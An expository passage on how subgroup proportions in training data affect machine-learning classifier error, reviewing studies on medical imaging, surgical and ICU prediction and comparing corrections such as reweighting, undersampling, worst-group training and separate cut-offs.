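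### Changing the mix but not the total

If the mix stays constant, the developer cannot use learning curves to tell shared-rule error from irreducible error, because neither shrinks as the sample grows. In the second experiment, the developer therefore keeps the total number of examples the same and varies the minority's share, ideally from 0% to 100%. Stopping short of 50% can be misleading, because in the cut-off example nothing changes until the minority supplies half of the examples. If the minority's error is still high when all the examples come from the minority, the mix is not the cause of the remaining error.

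The total number of training examples can't exceed the number available from the smaller group, because the 100% setting draws every example from that group. If the groups have different base rates, changing the mix also changes the overall share of positives, which shifts the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The developer can avoid this by sampling the same proportion of positives from each group.

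Each group's error matters as well as the gap between groups. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) describes a face detector that became worse at finding women when it was trained without any women's faces, yet the gap between the sexes narrowed. Someone who looked only at the gap might conclude that leaving women's faces out of the training data helped women.

### Equal numbers and separate models

Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, ran the third and fourth experiments on the records of 52,499 surgical patients at a hospital in St Louis. They trained five types of classifier to predict death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. The sample included 39,838 white patients and 10,207 Black patients. Only 2.7% of the Black patients died, so the classifiers had about 275 deaths to learn the group's pattern from.

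The researchers cut the number of white patients to match the number of Black patients. The differences in error rates between the groups remained, and several grew. The classifiers missed fewer cases among Black patients but more among white patients. This suggests that the classifiers had been fitted to the white majority to some extent, and that they also became less accurate for white patients when the sample shrank.

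Logistic regression, the simplest model, varied most in performance. If too little data had been the main problem, flexible models should have been affected most, because they need more data. Training a separate model for each group somewhat reduced the disparities by both race and sex, as one would expect if using one rule for every group was part of the cause.

The sample had almost equal numbers of women and men, but all five classifiers still missed more cases of kidney injury among women and raised fewer false alarms for them. A shortage of women cannot explain this. Kidney injury was less common among women (4.8%, compared with 7.8% of men), so a likely explanation is that fewer women had predicted risks above the shared threshold. Training a separate model for each group can change where that threshold falls among the group's predicted risks, so an improvement does not prove that the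 groups' patterns differ.

When Tripathi and colleagues compared only patients with similar recorded characteristics, many gaps changed and some reversed. They concluded that differences in those characteristics explained only part of the gaps, and suggested that the records might lack important details about the operations or the patients' social circumstances.

In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that fitting a separate model to each group produced more error for both groups than a shared model did, because each separate model had only its own group's examples to learn from.

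### Conflicting results for chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases, to test how the proportion of female patients in the training set affects a classifier. They trained networks on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female, each with the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the comparison with 20 random splits of the data.

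Each sex had worse results when the training set contained none of its images. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average result across the diseases was significantly worse than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex, so replacing half of a group's images with images of the other sex did not measurably worsen the group's results. The researchers found the same tendency with two other types of network and in the CheXpert dataset.

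Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) re-examined both datasets in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients had up to 184 images, so the researchers kept one per patient, preferably one that showed disease. They trained a separate network for each disease on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, and repeated this with ten splits.

They agreed that the mix of men and women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but found that it did not fully explain the gaps. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the networks did better on men in the NIH data even when every training image came from a woman. In the CheXpert data, the networks did better on women.

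The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, as these invented areas under the ROC curve show.

| Training images | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All from men | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Half from each sex | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| All from women | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Larrazabal and colleagues examined how each sex's result changed with the sex mix of the training sample, which means comparing the rows. Weng and colleagues also examined which sex had better results, by comparing the columns. The mix can affect results for both sexes while something else keeps results better for men. The studies also differed in how many images they used per patient and whether they equalised the number of cases between the sexes, either of which could change the size of the effect.

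Anatomy was one suggested cause of the remaining gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can hide signs of lung disease even from human radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every X-ray, but the gap remained. An anatomical cause should also have favoured the same sex in both datasets, but the favoured sex differed between them.

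They found a better clue by training on one dataset and testing on the other. For pneumothorax, a large gap between the sexes appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on. This suggests the problem lay in the NIH test images or their labels. Results also improved when they preferred images that showed disease, which they took as evidence that many "no finding" labels were wrong.

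Chest drains may also contribute. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports worse predictions in both datasets for patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. If these combinations are more common in one sex, the network will do worse on that sex whatever the ratio of men to women in the training sample.

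### Kidneys, skin lesions and brain scans

Training on the other sex can even improve a group's results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained networks to outline organs in CT scans, using only men's scans or only women's. They scored each outline by its overlap with one drawn by a person. In one dataset, the score for men's kidneys was about 6% lower after training on women's scans. In another, the score for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher after training on men's scans, a small but statistically significant difference.

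Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans covered a wider range of anatomy. The standard deviation of left kidney volume was 80 millilitres among men and 69 among women in the first dataset, and 43 and 37 in the second. If that explanation is right, the variety of the images matters more than the sex of the patients. The explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the range of kidney sizes independently of sex.

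The effect of the mix can also depend on which attribute defines the groups. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) drew training sets from 35,884 images of skin lesions, controlling the proportions of each sex and age group. Differences in performance between the sexes mostly followed the mix, but the networks always did best on younger patients, even when most of the training images came from older ones.

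Balanced training does not guarantee equal results either. Raumanns and colleagues cite *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, in which a network trained on equal numbers of women and men detected the disease markedly better in women.

### When the mix matters

In December 2025, Alloula, Jones and colleagues tried to explain these differences in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They used chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, online comments and coloured images of digits. In the main experiments, they first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then continued training it on 11 different mixes with the same total number of examples. One group's share of the mix ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They repeated the training nine times for each mix.

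They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the training set. The slope is the estimated gain when the group goes from none of the training set to all of it. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 (14 percentage points). The table gives examples, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines. The first column of results is for continued training of the whole network, and the second is for training only the last layer.

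| Data and attribute | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, source of the images | 12.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Skin lesions, sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments, mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| X-rays, frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-rays, sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions, random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The two groups in the random split differ only at random, so the mix cannot matter, and the slope there shows how large a slope can be by chance. By that standard, the slopes for age and sex in the X-rays are negligible. But all these models had already trained on both groups in the first stage, so a share of 0% in the second stage is a milder test than the one by Larrazabal and colleagues, whose networks trained on no X-rays from the missing sex. When Alloula and colleagues trained models in a single stage, the effects were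 much larger.

They then checked whether the mix mattered more for groups that were scarce in the first stage, had poor results after it, or had few positives or few negatives. None of these explanations held consistently across the datasets, but two held in particular ones. In the online comments, initial accuracy and class imbalance each had a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value with sensitivity to the mix. In the X-rays, initial accuracy was also significantly correlated with sensitivity. The group's initial share had no statistically significant correlation with it in any dataset.

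Their explanation is that the mix of women and men in the training sample matters when the model's internal representations differ between the sexes. The model's last layer turns these representations into labels. If sick women and sick men have similar representations, and healthy women and healthy men do too, a last layer trained on one sex should work for the other. Otherwise, it needs examples from both.

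In the digit images, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. A network that can do this for red digits can also do it for green ones, so the mix of colours hardly mattered. But learning that 2 is even and 3 is odd does not help with 8 and 9, and accuracy on digits above 5, or on those below it, dropped sharply when that group's share of the training data fell.

To measure how far apart the representations are, Alloula and colleagues used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in the same region. They proved that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ among positives and among negatives, then two classifiers trained on different mixes satisfy

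$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

Here $\text{Acc}'_g$ and $\text{Acc}''_g$ are the two classifiers' balanced accuracies for group $g$, and $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are their balanced accuracies for everyone. In the proof, each classifier's last layer divides the possible representations into a positive and a negative region. For people with the same true label, a group's chance of falling in either region is within $\varepsilon$ of everyone's. Each classifier's accuracy for the group is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its accuracy for everyone, so the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies for the group can exceed their overall difference by at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the classifiers' overall accuracies differ by half a percentage point, their accuracies for the group can differ by at most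 4.5 points.

The theorem applies only if the representation stays fixed, as it does when a developer retrains just the last layer. A small distance guarantees that the mix matters little, but the mix may matter little even when the distance is large.

The theorem is hard to apply to real data because the distance is hard to measure. In the skin data, even random groups had a measured distance above 0.25, probably because the test set had only 1,000 images. That put the limit on the difference in accuracy above 50 points, which is too high to be useful. The researchers also measured the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. This can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers, so a small measured distance does not strictly meet the theorem's condition.

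The evidence for the wider hypothesis is therefore mainly correlational. Attributes with more distinct representations tended to have steeper slopes. When the researchers trained the whole network, either in a second stage or from the start, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset had only about five to eleven attributes, so each correlation is imprecise.

The hypothesis was also useful for predicting the behavior of two large models, each already trained on more than a million medical images. Their representations differed most between types of X-ray procedure and between views, and less between demographic groups. As predicted, balancing the training data by procedure or view raised average accuracy for those groups by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

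To test whether the representations cause the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty to the first stage of training to push the groups' representations closer together. In the X-ray data, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope fell from 1 point to zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but the theorem does not explain it, because a distance of 0.87 is far too large to give a useful limit. Overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalised model may have been less sensitive to the mix partly because it had learned less about the disease.

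Before paying for more data, a developer can measure the distance between groups and compare it with the distance between random groups of the same size. If the two distances are similar, collecting more varied or better-labelled examples from everyone may be a better use of the money than balancing the groups. However, Alloula and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed, so every example they added from one group replaced one from the other. Their slopes therefore do not show how much a group would gain from extra examples if the developer kept all the existing ones.

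## Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on which kind of error the retraining experiments revealed. If it is mainly estimation error, the most direct correction is to collect more examples from the group.

### How much more of the group to collect

Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as the sum of three terms:

$$e_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

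The first term shrinks only as the group's own count $n_g$ grows, while the second shrinks as the total count $n$ grows, whichever group the examples come from. As in the earlier learning curves, the constants describe how large the removable error is, the exponents describe how fast it shrinks, and $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data is added.

If the total is fixed, only the first term depends on the mix. Its contribution to the overall error is the sum of $\gamma_g\sigma_g^2/(\alpha_g n)^p$ over the groups, where $\gamma_g$ is a group's population share and $\alpha_g$ its training share. At the best mix, swapping one example for one from another group gains nothing, so $\gamma_g\sigma_g^2/\alpha_g^{\,p+1}$ must be the same for every group. This gives

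$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

If the groups are equally hard to learn and $p$ is 1, each group's training share should be proportional to the square root of its population share. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then make up 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25%, of the training sample. The table shows the first term for a sample of 1,000, with $\sigma_g^2 = 10$ in both groups.

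| Minority's training share | Minority | Majority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the minority's share of the sample to 25% lowers its error by six percentage points and raises the majority's by only 0.2 points. Even a developer who cares only about overall error should therefore give the minority a larger share of the sample than it has of the population. The best share would be 40% if the minority's $\sigma_g^2$ were four times the majority's, and 19% if the groups were equally hard to learn but $p$ were 0.5.

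The formula assumes that examples from other groups never do harm, so it leaves out shared-rule error. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their skin-lesion data. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Five datasets and a pilot sample

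Rolf and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, records of online courses and US census data. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied the mix from all one group to all the other. Overall error changed little across the middle of the range, but each group's error could change a lot. In the photographs, overall error rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

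The fitted constants differed widely between datasets. For the photographs, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own examples, with exponents of about 0.5, so halving the removable error would take four times as many of them. In the reviews, course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered more. None of the fitted exponents for a group's own count reached 1, and some were close to zero, so 25% is only an illustration, not a target.

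A developer could estimate the constants from a pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, the chosen mixes gave a lower average worst-group error than equal numbers or population proportions, without raising the overall error. But the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across the ten pilots when the new sample had 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% when it had 40,000. A pilot of this size can't reliably determine the mix for a much larger sample.

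Adding minority examples sometimes helps the majority as well. *MIME*, by Chari, Ba and colleagues, reports this on six datasets, though majority accuracy fell again as they kept adding minority examples. They define the minority as the group that is harder to classify. More of its cases lie near the boundary between the labels, where examples are most useful for placing the boundary. This reasoning fails if the two groups' correct boundaries are far apart.

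### Adding records from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own patient records for training may add records from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tried this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its records, added 1,000 from another hospital, and measured the change in accuracy on 400 test records from the original hospital.

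At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy for White and Black patients but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, overall accuracy rose while accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell markedly, even when the added data came from that same hospital. Some hospitals benefited from nearly every source, and others from almost none.

Tan, Shen and Chen looked for a rule for identifying useful sources. In their main experiments, the change in a group's accuracy had no significant relationship with the group's share of the added data, the number of its members added, or how closely those members resembled the hospital's own patients. But sources tended to raise the accuracy of the minority groups when they narrowed the gap between the fraction of a group that the model labels positive and the fraction that is truly positive.

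That link is partly arithmetic, because the gap arises when missed cases and false alarms do not cancel out, so a group with a wide gap cannot have a low error rate. To use the gap as a guide, a developer needs labelled cases from the hospital in question and must retrain the model for every candidate source.

They also tried recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs, without reversing the risk order of any two patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source.

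| Patients | Best | Best, recalibrated | Median | Median, recalibrated | Worst | Worst, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Combining the best source with recalibration gave the largest gains for White and "Other" patients. A suitable source can improve how the model ranks patients, and recalibration then adjusts the predicted risks so that the threshold is appropriate. For Black patients, the best source did slightly better without recalibration, although the margins of error overlap.

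Tan, Shen and Chen write that the combination also improved the worst outcomes, but their figures show this only for White patients. With the worst source, recalibration worsened results for the other two groups, probably because it used only 200 records with the same mix of patients as the training data. At a hospital where 2% of patients are "Other", about four of those records would come from that group, so the adjustment would mostly suit White patients. The gains from the best source are probably too high, because they are the best of several noisy results.

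### Objections to collecting more

Targeted collection burdens members of a small group more than other people. Suppose a city has 100,000 people, 10,000 of them in a minority group, and a developer wants a sample of 10,000 that is 25% minority. The developer must recruit one in four minority members but only one in twelve of everyone else. Rolf and colleagues warn that such efforts can bypass consent or subject a group to extra surveillance.

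Collecting more records does not help if the recorded outcomes are wrong, as with the biased ratings of job candidates. In the United States, women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated for postpartum depression, so medical records probably miss more of their cases. A developer would do better to pay for screening a random sample of the women and correct the labels.

### Reweighting and copying examples

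A developer who has to work with a fixed dataset can give some examples more weight in the loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_g w_g \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Setting $w_g = \gamma_g/\alpha_g$ reweights the sample to match the population's mix of groups. If the sample already has that mix, every weight is 1 and nothing changes. To make two groups count equally in a 90-to-10 sample, the developer must give each minority example nine times the weight of a majority example.

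In the blood-test example with the squared penalty, giving both groups equal influence moves the cut-off from 0.52 to 0.60. The minority's error falls from 18% to 10%, but the majority's rises from 2% to 10%, and overall error rises from 3.6% to 10%. The cause of the error remains, because both groups still share one cut-off.

Weights also make the result noisier. If 100 minority examples have weight 9 and 900 majority examples have weight 1, the weighted average loss is about as variable as an average over 360 equally weighted examples, provided losses vary equally in both groups. A sample with 500 people from each group would give the groups the same influence with the precision of 1,000 examples. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when a group had a very small training share, and its advantage shrank as the mix improved. Weighting did little for the course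 and census data and worsened the results for book reviews.

Example weights can lose their effect in large networks. Once a network fits every training example, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying them by a weight changes little. Example weights have more influence if the developer stops training earlier or penalises large network parameters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites earlier work in which discarding majority examples lowered minority error in large networks where upweighting the minority had failed.

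Another common scheme sets the weights by group and label together:

$$w_{g,y} = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

These weights make the base rates equal in the weighted data but leave each group's total weight unchanged, so they do not give a small group more influence. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the sample and has a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. The overall base rate is then 10.7%, so positive examples get a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, in the minority and 10.7/10, or 1.07, in the majority. The scheme therefore reduces the influence of the minority's positive examples, which are already scarce.

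Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this situation 3,000 times. With logistic regression, the minority's missed-case rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of that change came from worse results for the minority. The minority's missed-case rate rose with all six types of classifier they tried, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

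For a minority with a lower base rate than the majority, the same weights cut the missed-case rate by 11.2 points. The simulations used correct labels, but if a group's recorded base rate is low because doctors overlooked its cases, as may happen with postpartum depression, raising its predicted risk could correct an error. A developer should therefore find out why the base rates differ before using these weights.

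Copying minority examples, or drawing them more often during training, has much the same effect as weighting them, and a flexible model can memorise the copies.

### Discarding majority examples

The developer can instead remove majority examples at random until the groups are equal in size. This increases estimation error for the majority, by an amount that depends on how many majority examples remain. In the earlier task of learning each group's baseline, cutting 9,500 majority examples to 500 raises the majority's extra error from 0.01% of the noise variance to 0.2%, while cutting 95 to 5 raises it from 1.1% to 20%.

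*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains how a smaller sample can produce a better rule. It studies classifiers that separate the training examples perfectly and place the boundary as far as possible from both labels. With a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so only those two examples determine its position. In a larger sample, they tend to be more extreme.

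Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3.5 for negatives and +3.5 for positives. The highest score among 10,000 negatives is on average 3.85 above their centre, at 0.35, and the lowest among 100 positives is on average 2.51 below theirs, at 0.99. The boundary falls midway between these scores, near 0.67 instead of 0, and misses about 0.23% of positives, ten times as many as it would at zero. If the developer keeps only 100 negatives, the two extremes are on average equally far from zero, and the boundary returns to around zero.

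The benefit of discarding examples depends on the tails of the distribution. If scores were spread evenly within fixed limits, the extremes of both samples would lie close to those limits, and discarding examples would not help. When the groups differ in size rather than the classes, the extremes of the larger groups tilt the boundary towards a shortcut, such as the background in a photograph of a bird.

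Chaudhuri and colleagues then took networks trained in the ordinary way and retrained the last layer on balanced subsamples. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% and average accuracy from 89% to 93%. On celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, but average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* approaches the question by asking how much majority examples can tell an algorithm about the minority. It assumes that the same features imply the same risk in both groups, so there is no conflict between their patterns. The lowest excess error that any algorithm can guarantee is then at least a constant multiple of

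$$\bigl(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

where $\tau$ is the overlap between the groups' features, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions. With no overlap, the majority count drops out of the formula, and discarding majority examples costs little. With 100 minority examples, 10,000 majority examples and an overlap of 0.5, the limit is about a third as high, so an algorithm that keeps all the data could do much better.

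The paper also collects worst-group accuracies from earlier experiments.

| Dataset | After discarding | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Celebrity portraits | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Online comments | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Pairs of sentences | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Discarding 97% of the training data for the portraits reduced performance only slightly. For the sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, discarding data reduced performance by nine points.

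### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

During training, the algorithm compares the groups' average losses and raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. In the blood-test example, it settles at a cut-off of 0.60, where both groups have an error of 10%. The developer doesn't have to choose the weights but does need a group label for every training example.

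The method can raise one group's error without lowering another's by much. Suppose the minority's irreducible error is 20% and the majority's error is 5%. The method would let the majority's error rise to 19% to lower the minority's from 20.1% to 20%. Once a large network fits every training example, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, so the method has almost no loss left to reduce. Developers therefore combine it with stronger penalties on large weights or stop training early.

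On the photographs and skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues found that worst-group training reduced the error of individual groups more effectively than weighted sampling. These gains may not hold if the makeup of the minority group changes between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested such a change by altering the mix of species in the minority group of bird photographs, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

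### Recent comparisons

How a developer balances the data can matter a great deal. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of Swin-Tiny, an image network, differed dramatically between discarding, copying and upweighting examples. Average accuracy was nearly identical across the three methods when they were used to balance classes.

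*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared more than a dozen methods on seven image datasets, with each method tuned separately on each dataset. The table gives results for the worse-off group as percent accuracy, except for the two skin datasets, where it gives the area under the ROC curve times 100.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Resampling | Worst-group training | Separate classifiers | Random image changes |
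|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (portraits) | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| FairFace (faces) | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.7 |
| Facet (people) | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k (skin) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 84.5 |

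Resampling beat average-loss training on three of the seven datasets and worst-group training on two, mostly by small margins. Random image changes, such as rotating a picture or altering its colours, matched or beat it on all seven. They show the network each example in many forms, which probably reduces estimation error for every group.

Two features of the comparison favoured average-loss training. Tan, Hu and Zhang trained many versions with different settings and kept the one that came closest to the best result seen for each group, so average-loss training already benefited from group-by-group evaluation. The smaller group also made up roughly a quarter or more of the images in every dataset. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting and worst-group training helped most when a group was almost absent, a case this comparison did not test.

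A developer can reasonably start by tuning ordinary training, then choose among the resulting models by their error in each group, and then add random changes to the examples where the data allow it. If the minority group's share is very small, a good next test is to discard majority examples, which takes little compute. Whatever the method, the developer needs enough new test cases from the minority group to confirm that the group's error has fallen.

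### When the groups need different rules

Adding a feature that separates the groups removes shared-rule error. The most useful feature is often the cause of the difference between the groups, rather than group membership. If the minority's blood scores were higher because many of its members took a certain medicine, recording the medicine would correct the cut-off for everyone who takes it, including majority members. But the model still has to learn the feature's effect from the people who have it. Rolf and colleagues found that adding group membership as a feature could increase the error for groups that made up a very small share of the training data.

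Training a separate model for each group goes further, setting $\tau_g$ to zero in the scaling law so that a group gains nothing from other groups' examples. As with separate baselines, this helps only if the groups' patterns differ enough. Separate classifiers did slightly better than average-loss training for the worse-off group in two of the datasets above, but almost 20 points worse on the bird photographs. The groups there are the backgrounds, so a classifier trained only on pictures with water has few landbirds to learn from.

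A third option is to keep one model but give each group its own cut-off. This suits a model that ranks people well within each group but whose shared cut-off is wrong for one of them, as seemed to be the case for "no finding" labels on chest X-rays. Ionescu and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to reweighting when the aim is to equalise missed-case rates. Lowering a group's cut-off to catch more sick people also raises that group's false-alarm rate.

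Choosing the cut-off also requires enough labelled positives from the group. With only 40, the missed-case rate at the chosen cut-off would be very uncertain.

Separate models and cut-offs can give two people with identical features different decisions because they belong to different groups. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In medicine, doctors and researchers disagree about using race as an input, and developers often remove it. Other features may still reveal race, and Ionescu and colleagues note that corrections such as reweighting may then have less predictable effects.

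Corrections that require the organisation to know each person's group at the moment of decision also have practical difficulties. Some people will refuse to state their group, some records may be wrong, and some people belong to several groups. If one group has an easier cut-off, applicants also have a reason to misreport. Using group labels only in training and testing avoids most of these problems, though the labels still need consent and protection.

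### When the group is too small

Some groups have too few members for any of these corrections to work. Twelve people don't provide enough data to train a separate model or set a reliable cut-off, and giving them a large weight mostly amplifies their individual quirks. The organisation then has to decide whether to use the classifier on that group at all.

An organization using a classifier can withhold automated decisions from an underrepresented group until it has better evidence. This prevents errors by the classifier but also denies members of the group any benefit from it, such as earlier detection of a disease. The choice should therefore be compared with what would happen without the classifier. If the alternative is no screening, even a classifier that misses many cases may find some patients in time, provided that nobody treats a negative result as ruling out the disease.

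The organisation can also have people review the group's cases. This may take little staff time because the group is small. If it makes up 1% of 10,000 cases a month and each review takes five minutes, the extra work is about eight hours a month. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system that uses models for particular subgroups and divides cases between software and clinicians. However, reviewers may also have little experience with the group, and they may defer to the classifier if they see its answer first. The organisation should measure the reviewers' errors too and check that members of the group do not wait longer for a decision.

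If the organisation uses the classifier anyway, it should state the limit in terms that a user can act on. "Tested on 12 patients from this group, of whom three had the disease" is more informative than a general warning about bias. Such a statement protects patients only if the doctor can tell who belongs to the group and has another way to diagnose them.
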